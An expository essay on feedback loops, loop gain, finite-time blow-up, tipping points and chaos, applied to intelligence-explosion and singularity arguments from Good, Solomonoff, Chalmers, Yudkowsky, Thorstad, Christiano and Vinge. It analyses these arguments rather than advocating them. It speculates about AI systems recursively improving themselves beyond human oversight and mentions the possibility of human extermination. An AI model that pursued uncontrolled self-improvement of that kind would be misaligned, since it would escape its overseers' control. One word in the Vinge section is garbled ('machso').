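# Whether feedback-driven systems cross thresholds that cannot be predicted, and what this means for singularity arguments

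## How feedback produces thresholds, and what "unpredictable" can mean

Feedback is the return of part of a system's output to its input. A savings account has it, because interest earns interest, and so does a house with a thermostat. After a disturbance, some feedback systems settle, while others run away, moving further and further from their original state. A threshold is the value of some condition at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, for example from settling to running away. Engineers routinely compute such thresholds. People have also looked for them in world population, the world economy, stock markets, lakes and ocean currents, where nobody has a diagram of how the parts connect.

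The subject has drawn wider attention because of an argument about artificial intelligence. If machines can design better machines, the argument goes, each improvement will help produce the next, and change will eventually become far faster than ever before. This supposed break is usually called the technological singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence arrives and earlier forecasting methods stop working. Critics reply that forecasts of such breaks have a poor record, and that proponents assume the feedback they need to demonstrate. Both sides rely on the word "unpredictable", which covers several different situations that simple arithmetic can distinguish.

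### Loop gain

Feedback is negative when it works against a change and positive when it causes further change in the same direction. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener gives the household thermostat as an example of negative feedback. It makes the furnace burn more fuel when the house is too cold and less when it is too warm. Positive feedback occurs in the atmosphere, where warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and warms the air further.

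The strength of a loop matters as much as its direction. Loop gain, g, is the amount of further change that one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. Suppose something pushes a system by 1 and g is 0.5. The first trip adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, the next 0.125, and the total approaches 2. The final change, X, is the original push plus the gX that the loop adds, so X = 1 + gX and therefore X = 1/(1 − g). A push of 1 ends as 2 when g is 0.5, as 10 when g is 0.9, and as 100 when g is 0.99.

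At g = 1 the shortcut fails, because each trip returns as much as went in and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each trip returns more than went in. At g = 1.1, the total passes 1,000 within fifty trips.

Positive feedback, then, does not by itself mean runaway. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis for earth scientists, calls the opposite belief a "not-uncommon misconception". In his simple climate model a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 1.2 to 1.3°C before any feedback acts. Feedbacks with a combined loop gain of 0.5 would double that figure, and the warming would then stop. (Roe writes f for loop gain and keeps the word "gain" for the total amplification. LibreTexts, an online textbook library, warns that some climate researchers define "gain" differently.)

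The curve 1/(1 − g) steepens sharply as g nears 1, so a given error in measuring g makes forecasts less reliable there, where they matter most. If g is measured as 0.5, give or take 0.05, the predicted total amplification is between 1.8 and 2.2. The same error around 0.9 gives a range of 6.7 to 20. Around 0.97, it leaves open whether the system settles at all.

The combined effect of feedback loops is also easy to get wrong, because it depends on the sum of their gains. Roe gives an example in which one feedback would multiply a push by 1.5 on its own and another would multiply it by 2, but together they multiply it by 6. Their gains are 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 5/6, and 1/(1 − 5/6) is 6. By the same arithmetic, two loops with gains of 0.5 would each double a push on their own, but together they have a total gain of 1 and reach the threshold. Finding each loop harmless on its own therefore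 doesn't show that the whole system is harmless.

Negative feedback also has thresholds, which come from delay. In a shower with a long pipe, a bather who finds the water cold turns the tap too far, gets scalding water some seconds later, and then turns it too far back. If each late correction is larger than the error it responds to, the swings grow. Wiener calculated that in a loop whose only peculiarity is a fixed delay, the feedback can be no stronger than 1 without the swings growing. He also set out a general test for linear systems, in which adding two inputs adds the two outputs. An engineer can use the system's response to different frequencies to work out whether a given amount of feedback will be stable or will end in "unrestrained and increasing oscillation". The engineer can therefore calculate the threshold before switching the machine on.

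### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

If g stays fixed above 1, every trip around the loop multiplies the change by the same factor, so growth is exponential. The quantity gets very large but is finite at every date. It can become infinite at a particular date only if the loop strengthens as the quantity grows.

A simple growth law covers all the cases:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the size of the thing growing, dx/dt is the amount it adds per year, c is a constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on size. The percentage growth rate is c·x^(p−1). When p is below 1, that rate falls as x rises, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p equals 1, the rate and the doubling time are constant. When p is above 1, the rate rises with x and the doubling times shrink, which is called hyperbolic growth.

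If x starts at 1 and c is 0.02 a year, growth begins at 2% a year whatever p is. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. This endless series of intervals adds up to 50 years, so the equation gives an infinite value at year 50. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

For any exponent p above 1, x^(1−p) starts at 1 and falls at the constant rate c(p − 1). It reaches zero after 1/(c(p − 1)) years, and at that point x becomes infinite.

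| Exponent p | x after 25 years | x after 45 years | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | year 500 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | year 100 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10.00 | year 50 |

After 25 years, the rows for p = 1 and p = 1.1 differ by little more than 1%, which is less than the error in many historical statistics, yet only p = 1.1 has a blow-up date. Even an analyst who knew that p lay between 1.05 and 1.15 could place the date only between year 333 and year 1,000. Early data are of little use for predicting the date because the growth curves for different exponents diverge late.

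No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must fail by the predicted date. With p = 2, the formula gives x = 50 in year 49 and x = −50 in year 51, but neither a population nor an economy can have a negative size. The equation fails because it leaves something out, such as food, space, or the time it takes to build things. Roe makes the same point about loop gains of 1 and above, where the model breaks down because it omits the other physical process that must eventually bring a real system to a new equilibrium.

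The date is still informative, because growth that has followed the law so far must stop following it before the blow-up. But we cannot work out from the equation whether growth will then level off, slow down or collapse, or how large x will be when the change comes. An equation fitted in 1960 to world population became famous for its blow-up date.

### Tipping points

A system can also change abruptly without running away. At a tipping point, a stable state disappears and the system moves to another one. The standard picture is a ball resting in one of two valleys. As the landscape slowly tilts, the ball's valley gets shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls into the other valley and stays there.

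The picture has a simple equation behind it:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

The term x is a positive feedback, because a larger x pushes x up further. The term −x³ is the limiting process that the growth law lacked. The number a represents a slowly changing outside condition. As long as a lies between about −0.385 and 0.385, the system has two stable states, a low one and a high one. If the system starts in the low state with a = 0, where x is −1, and a rises slowly, x drifts only to about −0.58 by the time a reaches 0.385. Above that value, the low state disappears and x climbs to about 1.15. The system then stays in the high state until a falls below −0.385, so lowering a back to 0.38 does not reverse the change.

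The size of the jump and the state it leads to are both finite here, and anyone who has the equation can compute them. Prediction is hard in practice because nobody has the equation for a lake or a forest, and because the state changes so little before the jump. Some systems do recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold (critical slowing down), which may give warning.

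Physicists use the wider term bifurcation for any sudden change in behaviour when a condition passes some value. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) gives the example of a fluid heated from below, which starts to circulate in rolls once the temperature gradient exceeds a threshold.

### Chaos

The same article describes how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across a third kind of problem. Around 1960 he was running a simplified weather model of twelve variables on an early office computer. To look more closely at part of a run, he restarted it using numbers from an earlier printout. The printout had rounded them to three decimal places, while the computer worked with more. This tiny difference doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the new weather bore no resemblance to the old.

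A rounding error of at most 0.0005 that doubles every four days grows about a thousandfold in forty days, which is consistent with Lorenz's account. At that rate, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurements would have extended his forecast by only about thirteen days.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the effect to three equations. He also proved that if a system stays within bounds and never settles into repeating itself, small differences in its starting state will in general grow. Beyond some point, therefore, no method can forecast the state of such a system without exact knowledge of the present. Lorenz noted that the atmosphere might not meet his assumptions in every respect, and that his results did not determine how long "very-long-range" was for real weather, which "could be a few days or a few centuries".

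A simple rule from the same paper illustrates this. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles it. If the original number was above one half, the rule then subtracts the result from 2. The same steps are applied to each new number. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.001 will differ by 0.002 after one step and 0.004 after two, and within ten steps they will bear no relation to each other. But almost any starting number, followed for long enough, spends about a tenth of its time in each tenth of the range, so the long-run statistics are predictable even though the exact path is not. Lorenz observed the same of turbulent fluids, whose details are irregular but whose statistics are often regular. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on a given January day three years ahead, but that January will almost certainly be colder than July.

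Chaos is therefore a poor model for a singularity, although popular writers sometimes confuse the two. In weather that follows Lorenz's equations, forecast errors grow unchecked for a while, but the weather itself stays bounded and need not cross any threshold.

### Maxwell, Wiener and Maruyama

Scientists were interested in small causes with large effects long before computers existed. In *Determinism and Free Will*, an essay he delivered in Cambridge in February 1873, the physicist Maxwell called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. He argued that approximate knowledge of the present is not enough to predict what happens under unstable conditions. His examples of "singular points" include a rock balanced on a mountainside, a spark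 that sets a forest on fire, and a little word that starts a war. A singular point in this sense is one where something too small to measure decides the outcome, and it has nothing to do with infinite values.

Maxwell also limited the claim in a way that bears on singularity arguments. He wrote that singular points are isolated and make up no appreciable part of the ordinary course of existence. Many predictions about human conduct therefore remain possible, especially statistical predictions about crowds.

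The engineering side of the subject developed separately and was mostly concerned with keeping systems steady. Roe credits the abstract idea of feedback to Harold Black, a telephone engineer who in 1927 was trying to cancel distortion in relay systems. Wiener extended the idea from machines to bodies. He compared a badly designed thermostat, which makes a house's temperature swing violently, with a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings past a cigarette in one direction and then the other without ever picking it up.

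Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that cybernetics had studied loops that counteract deviations and neglected loops that amplify them. One of his illustrations is a crack in a rock. Water collects in the crack, freezes and widens it, and the wider crack then collects more water. Another is a uniform agricultural plain on which one farmer happens to settle. Other farmers follow, someone opens a tool shop, and a village forms around it and eventually grows into a city. Because the plain was uniform, a historian will find no feature of the landscape that explains the city's location. Someone who understood the process could have predicted that a city would grow, but not where.

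Maruyama also showed how to tell the two kinds of loop apart by counting the links in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. The loop counteracts change if that number is odd and amplifies it if the number is even or zero. For example, more people in a city produce more garbage, which leads to more bacteria and more disease, and disease reduces the number of people. This loop has one such link, so it counteracts change. More people also bring modernization, which attracts more migrants to the city. This loop has no such links, so it amplifies change.

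The rule gives only the sign of the feedback. It does not show whether g is 0.2 or 1.2, which determines whether a deviation fades out or keeps growing. Maruyama recognised that the behaviour of a whole system depends on the strength of each loop, but his diagram contains only plus and minus signs. He also recognised that amplification can end, as when capital and investment increase each other until income tax takes a large enough share of the profits to stabilise the total. An argument from a self-reinforcing loop to a runaway therefore needs a value for g and some reason to think that g will stay above 1 for long enough to matter.

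### Four questions

Asking whether a threshold can be predicted combines four questions: whether it exists, when the system will cross it, how large and fast the change will be, and what will happen afterwards. In discussing size and speed, a discontinuity means a jump far larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. Fast growth can still follow a trend, as when a quantity that has doubled every year for decades doubles again.

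A microphone in a concert hall shows how much the answers can differ. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeakers, the amplifier makes it louder, and the loudspeakers send it back. When the loop gain passes 1, the system produces a familiar howl.

The system certainly has a threshold, and the sound engineer can find it before the concert by turning up the volume in the empty hall until the howl begins. The engineer can also tell which parts of the stage are dangerous, but cannot predict when the howl will occur during the performance, because the loop gain depends on how close the singer wanders to a loudspeaker.

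The size and speed of the howl can also be calculated. If the loudspeaker and microphone are three metres apart, sound takes about nine thousandths of a second to travel between them. At a loop gain of 1.1, a faint hum grows a thousandfold in about 73 trips, or two thirds of a second. At 1.01, the same growth takes around six seconds, which is long enough for someone to turn down the volume. In either case, the growth ends when the amplifier reaches its maximum power, so the engineer knows how loud the howl can get.

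How well we can predict what happens afterwards depends on how much detail we want. The resonances of the equipment and the hall largely determine the pitch of the howl, and it will last until someone turns the volume down or moves the microphone. We can't use acoustics to predict whether the singer will laugh it off or walk out.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A forecaster can be wrong about the date of a threshold but right that it exists, and proving that it exists does not establish the date. The claim that nothing can be forecast past a certain point concerns only the aftermath, and it needs its own support even if the rest of a singularity argument holds. It must also specify what cannot be forecast, since the chaos in Lorenz's equations makes the details of weather far in the future unpredictable but has little effect on how well climate can be predicted.

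## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1965

The best-known argument that a technological feedback loop has a threshold comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning. The passage that made the paper famous is three sentences long, and its reasoning has four steps:

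1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

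Few people would dispute that designing machines takes intellect, so Good's ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, design machines better than people do. This does not yet show that it could improve on its own design. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, adds the missing step. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines that people can design, so a machine that can beat the best human design can also beat its own.

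This establishes one round of improvement. An explosion needs many rounds, each large and quick enough, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee them. Good needed two further assumptions, which he left unstated. One is that each improvement adds enough ability to offset any increase in the difficulty of the next. The other is that nothing outside the loop, such as the time it takes to build a factory or run an experiment, limits it.

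His earlier versions of the argument are no more explicit about the first assumption, but they show what he meant by an explosion. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he proposed a route in which engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

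In a note to the same essay, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a claim about speed and doesn't require anything to become infinite. He also thought it "odds on" that machines would not hit a ceiling below the level of gifted people, but he offered no calculation.

### Two series

The kind of growth that follows depends on the unstated assumptions. Suppose a machine takes two years to double its ability, and each doubling lets it complete the next in half the time. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years, as in the growth law with an exponent of 2. If each doubling is instead twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty offsets the added ability. Every doubling then takes two years, and growth is only exponential, about a thousandfold every twenty years.

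Other assumptions give other series, all starting here from a first doubling of two years:

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 10% less time than the last | 13 years | 20 years |
| the same time as the last | 20 years | never |
| 10% more time than the last | 32 years | never |
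| twice as long as the last | 2,046 years | never |

If each doubling takes 10% more time than the last, rather than 10% less, growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time, but the time needed for a thousandfold gain only rises from 13 years to 32. A feedback loop can therefore change the world within a working life without producing a mathematical singularity.

The halving series comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later disowned the estimate he drew from it. As Chalmers recounts, Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubled every two years, then supposed that the researchers responsible were themselves running on the computers. Each doubling would then halve the calendar time needed for the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, since a machine could become faster without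 becoming more intelligent.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had published a fuller version eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and set it to 1 at the start. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. His model has two equations:

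dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first describes a constant budget, R, spent on artificial researchers, who become cheaper as x rises. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that x doubles every four years when c is 1, as he thought it did in 1985. When c is 2, x doubles every two years. Combining the equations gives

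dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

For large c the c² term dominates, and each doubling of the community takes about half as long as the last.

Solomonoff's main case assumed a yearly budget large enough to buy a tenth of the original community at the starting price. He calculated that the community's size, c, would become infinite after about 11 years. Solving the equation shows that the community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9.

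Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and he claimed only that hundredfold growth in those 11 years was very likely. Even that growth requires a dollar to buy about 8,700 times as much computing by the time c reaches 100 as it did at the start. Past improvement had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" for technologies not yet discovered. His equations also have no term for research becoming harder. They assume that twice as many researchers always produce twice the percentage improvement, so the model builds in the first assumption that Good left unstated.

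### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's reconstruction of Good's argument distinguishes AI that at least matches an average human, AI+ that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds unless what he calls a defeater intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

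Good's loop is needed only for the move from AI+ to AI++. For that step, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In feedback terms, the loop gain is at least 1. He also describes how the thesis could fail, since a 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Infinitely many such improvements would raise intelligence by a total of about 21%.

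Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Turing. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing and could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns design ability and not intelligence in general. The objection about timing is stronger. Chalmers can reply to the objection about intelligence that his argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, even if it isn't called intelligence.

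An audience member at Berkeley illustrated the weakness to Chalmers with a parody about a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, probably because pupils' brains have limited capacity and each round of better teaching would achieve less. Chalmers recounted this in a reply to 26 commentaries on his article. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

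Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing evidence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what returns a mind gets on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability it gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. Much of his case that the returns are high rests on human evolution. Hominid brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's over a few million years, and Yudkowsky saw no sign that each further gain required stronger selection. Natural selection itself did not improve during that time. He reasoned that if a process that never improves can produce steady gains, a process that uses its gains to improve its own search should accelerate.

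The fossil record is evidence against a sharp fall in returns between the chimpanzee and the human. It cannot show what happens above the human level, and it reflects evolution, which works by trial and error on whole animals, very differently from engineering. Yudkowsky described measuring these returns as an open problem and his essay as a start on it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad has made the most detailed opposing case. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and that proponents have not produced it. He called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the 2022 version of his paper, but more cautiously calls them "undersupported" in the published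 abstract.

Thorstad begins by noting that good ideas tend to become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The most relevant case is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, which held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry greatly expanded its research. A doubling took eighteen times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. Thorstad uses this figure against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued for an intelligence explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014) partly on the premise that roughly constant effort had produced such doublings.

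Correcting Bostrom's mistaken premise does not stop the loop. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty is only about 15% per doubling. Suppose machines do the research, and each doubling of their hardware also doubles their research output. Each doubling then takes about 57% as long as the last, and the infinite series that began with two years adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. The doublings keep getting shorter as long as each one raises research output by more than about 15%, and get longer if it raises output by less than that.

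Commenters made a more general version of this reply under Riley Harris's summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One cited work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) to argue that growth can be hyperbolic even when returns to research diminish strongly, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had presented diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, which proponents had to outweigh with evidence, and not as a decisive obstacle. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes Thorstad's case depend more on his other objections.

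One objection is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing but the last tenth can't shrink, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Making better hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. An editor had raised a similar doubt in a note printed with Good's 1962 essay, that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time.

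The best reply is that researchers can often work around a shortage. As one of the forum commenters observed, a developer who runs out of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This is more convincing for software than for power stations. But even an unavoidable bottleneck may still allow rapid growth. If a tenth of the work in every doubling always takes the same time, as in the nine-tenths example, the first ten doublings in the halving series take 5.6 years instead of 4. Growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but there is still a thousandfold increase in under six years.

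Thorstad's next objection is physical. Packing more transistors into the same area makes it harder to supply energy without overheating the chip, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Most of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it already had.

Defenders of the explosion accept that limits exist but deny that they are close enough to matter. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. As Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it, an intelligence explosion only has to lead fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole, which does not require unlimited growth. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that physics rules out superhuman machines, but a weaker one to Thorstad, who is mainly concerned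 with pace. Even if the final limits are distant, self-improvement would be slow if it had to stop for years at each nearer obstacle while someone invented a way around it.

Thorstad's last objection is that ability rises much more slowly than hardware improves. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, they found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips also rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would want to defend that claim.

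Chalmers acknowledges that an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a given opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Similarly, when small errors in a weather forecast double at regular intervals, as in Lorenz's simulation, a linear gain in forecasting range requires an exponential gain in precision, however able the forecaster is.

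Thorstad could accept both points and reply that research may be the same kind of problem, where exponential growth in ability produces only steady progress. Solomonoff had guessed the opposite in an afterthought to his essay, suggesting that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts would share knowledge far better than human colleagues can. Neither had measured how much more research a machine produces when its hardware doubles. Chess ratings and transistor counts are poor substitutes for that number, which researchers have since tried to estimate for AI software.

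### Runaway without a jump

Even if the loop does run away, it need not do so suddenly. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) describes two paths to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is swift and breaks sharply with history. A soft takeoff is slow and incremental, and it produces relatively stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement. A third possibility is that self-improvement starts gradually enough for people to see it coming, then compounds until it is extremely fast.

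Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended that view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one with a complete four-year period in which world economic output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even this "slow" takeoff would be fast, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, when the world economy normally grows by around 3%. A one-year doubling means growth of 100%. Christiano expected the slower doubling first because he thought a system that is very good at improving AI would have predecessors that are mediocre at it. People would use these as soon as they were worth using, so the acceleration would begin before the most capable system existed.

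People who expect a sudden takeoff point to the difference between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest change in the brain seems to have led to vastly greater abilities. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a large gain. AI developers, he argued, constantly pursue useful abilities and are less likely to miss one that a small change would produce. This is a reason to think a jump is less likely, but it doesn't rule one out, since developers may overlook things too.

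A jump could also happen without runaway growth. Bostrom suggested that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, which would be a discontinuity even if no further improvement followed. Thorstad regards this as a possibility with no evidence behind it, but his objections to sustained growth do not apply to a single leap.

People who can see a runaway coming may still have little time to respond. In the halving series, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the time left before the end always equals the length of the doubling just completed. An observer who accepts the trend only after a one-year doubling has one year left.

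Good's argument addresses only the first of the four questions about a threshold, whether it exists, and the answer is conditional. Once machines design better than people do, improvement runs away if the proportionality thesis holds and nothing outside the loop holds it back. The argument gives no date, though Good guessed 1978 in one essay, "for what it is worth", and in the 1965 paper thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong both times, which counts against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but not against the loop. The size and speed of the change depend on returns that he never estimated. Good wrote in 1959 that the aftermath might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and the loop gives no reason to expect one over the other.

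## Vinge's claim that the future cannot be seen past superhuman intelligence, 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, went further than Good. He claimed that people living before superhuman intelligence arrives cannot foresee what will come after it. Vinge (1993) argued this in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium in Ohio, and "the Singularity" became the usual name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

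Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could come about. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People and computers might become so closely linked that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades, and Vinge concluded that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

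Vinge expected a break because he compared machso intelligence with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines would run such trials faster still and create more intelligent successors at ever shorter intervals, as in Good's loop. He called this a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

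Vinge first came to the idea as a problem in writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, quotes Vinge recalling that he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. By 1993 Vinge thought that science-fiction writers in general were running into "an opaque wall across the future".

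Vinge credited an earlier use of the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it describes the end of a way of life rather than an inability to predict what will replace it. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity.

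Vinge's statements differ on how much can be known about the future past superhuman intelligence. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet in the 1993 essay he expected minds to communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows, and pieces of a self to be copied and merged. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, which differs from ours in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a human insight. Only strong superhumanity supports the claim that the future cannot be seen, because people could follow the reasoning of a fast human-like mind if they had enough time.

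Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" to support his claim that the future cannot be seen past superhuman intelligence. His main analogy was the rise of humankind among the animals. Three other arguments are more definite, and they support different conclusions.

### The moves of a better player

Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move, so a weaker player can't predict all of them. The argument is sound, but Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play. An adult can learn the best reply to every move in noughts and crosses, so a superhuman machine's moves in that game would not be surprising. As a reader of the entry pointed out, a person could also in principle work through the program's calculations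 on paper, so the principle holds only for people who lack the time to do that.

Someone can predict the result of a chess game without being able to predict the moves. A player rated 800 points above an opponent can expect about 99% of the points, so an onlooker who knows nothing about chess except the two ratings can forecast the winner.

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program becomes more capable, we become less sure of its next action and more sure of where its actions will lead. He illustrates this by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary one, RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from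 Deep Blue is probably a good one whose strength you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. The chess example supports him, but it relies on a known goal, which Vinge's future may lack. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and nobody can be equally sure what a superhuman machine will try to do. Yudkowsky answers that some inferences are still possible. Someone who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. This kind of reasoning allows forecasts about the means a machine would use, such as gathering energy, but reveals little about its goals.

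The example also depends on one player being stronger than the other. If two programs of equal strength play each other, we can't predict the winner from knowing that both want to win. In a world with many competing superhuman systems, an observer might be confident that people would lose any contest with them and still have no idea how contests between the systems would turn out.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

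Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, had a more general argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being smarter than we are. He gave its steps in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, and Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post, sets them out:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
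3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can be no scientific theory of historical development that serves as a basis for prediction.
5. Historicism, Popper's name for the search for such theories, is therefore misconceived.

Popper defended the second step by arguing that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that discovery would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this was not a logical proof. He later offered one in *The Open Universe* (1982), and said it would show that no "scientific predictor", human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

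He held that economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

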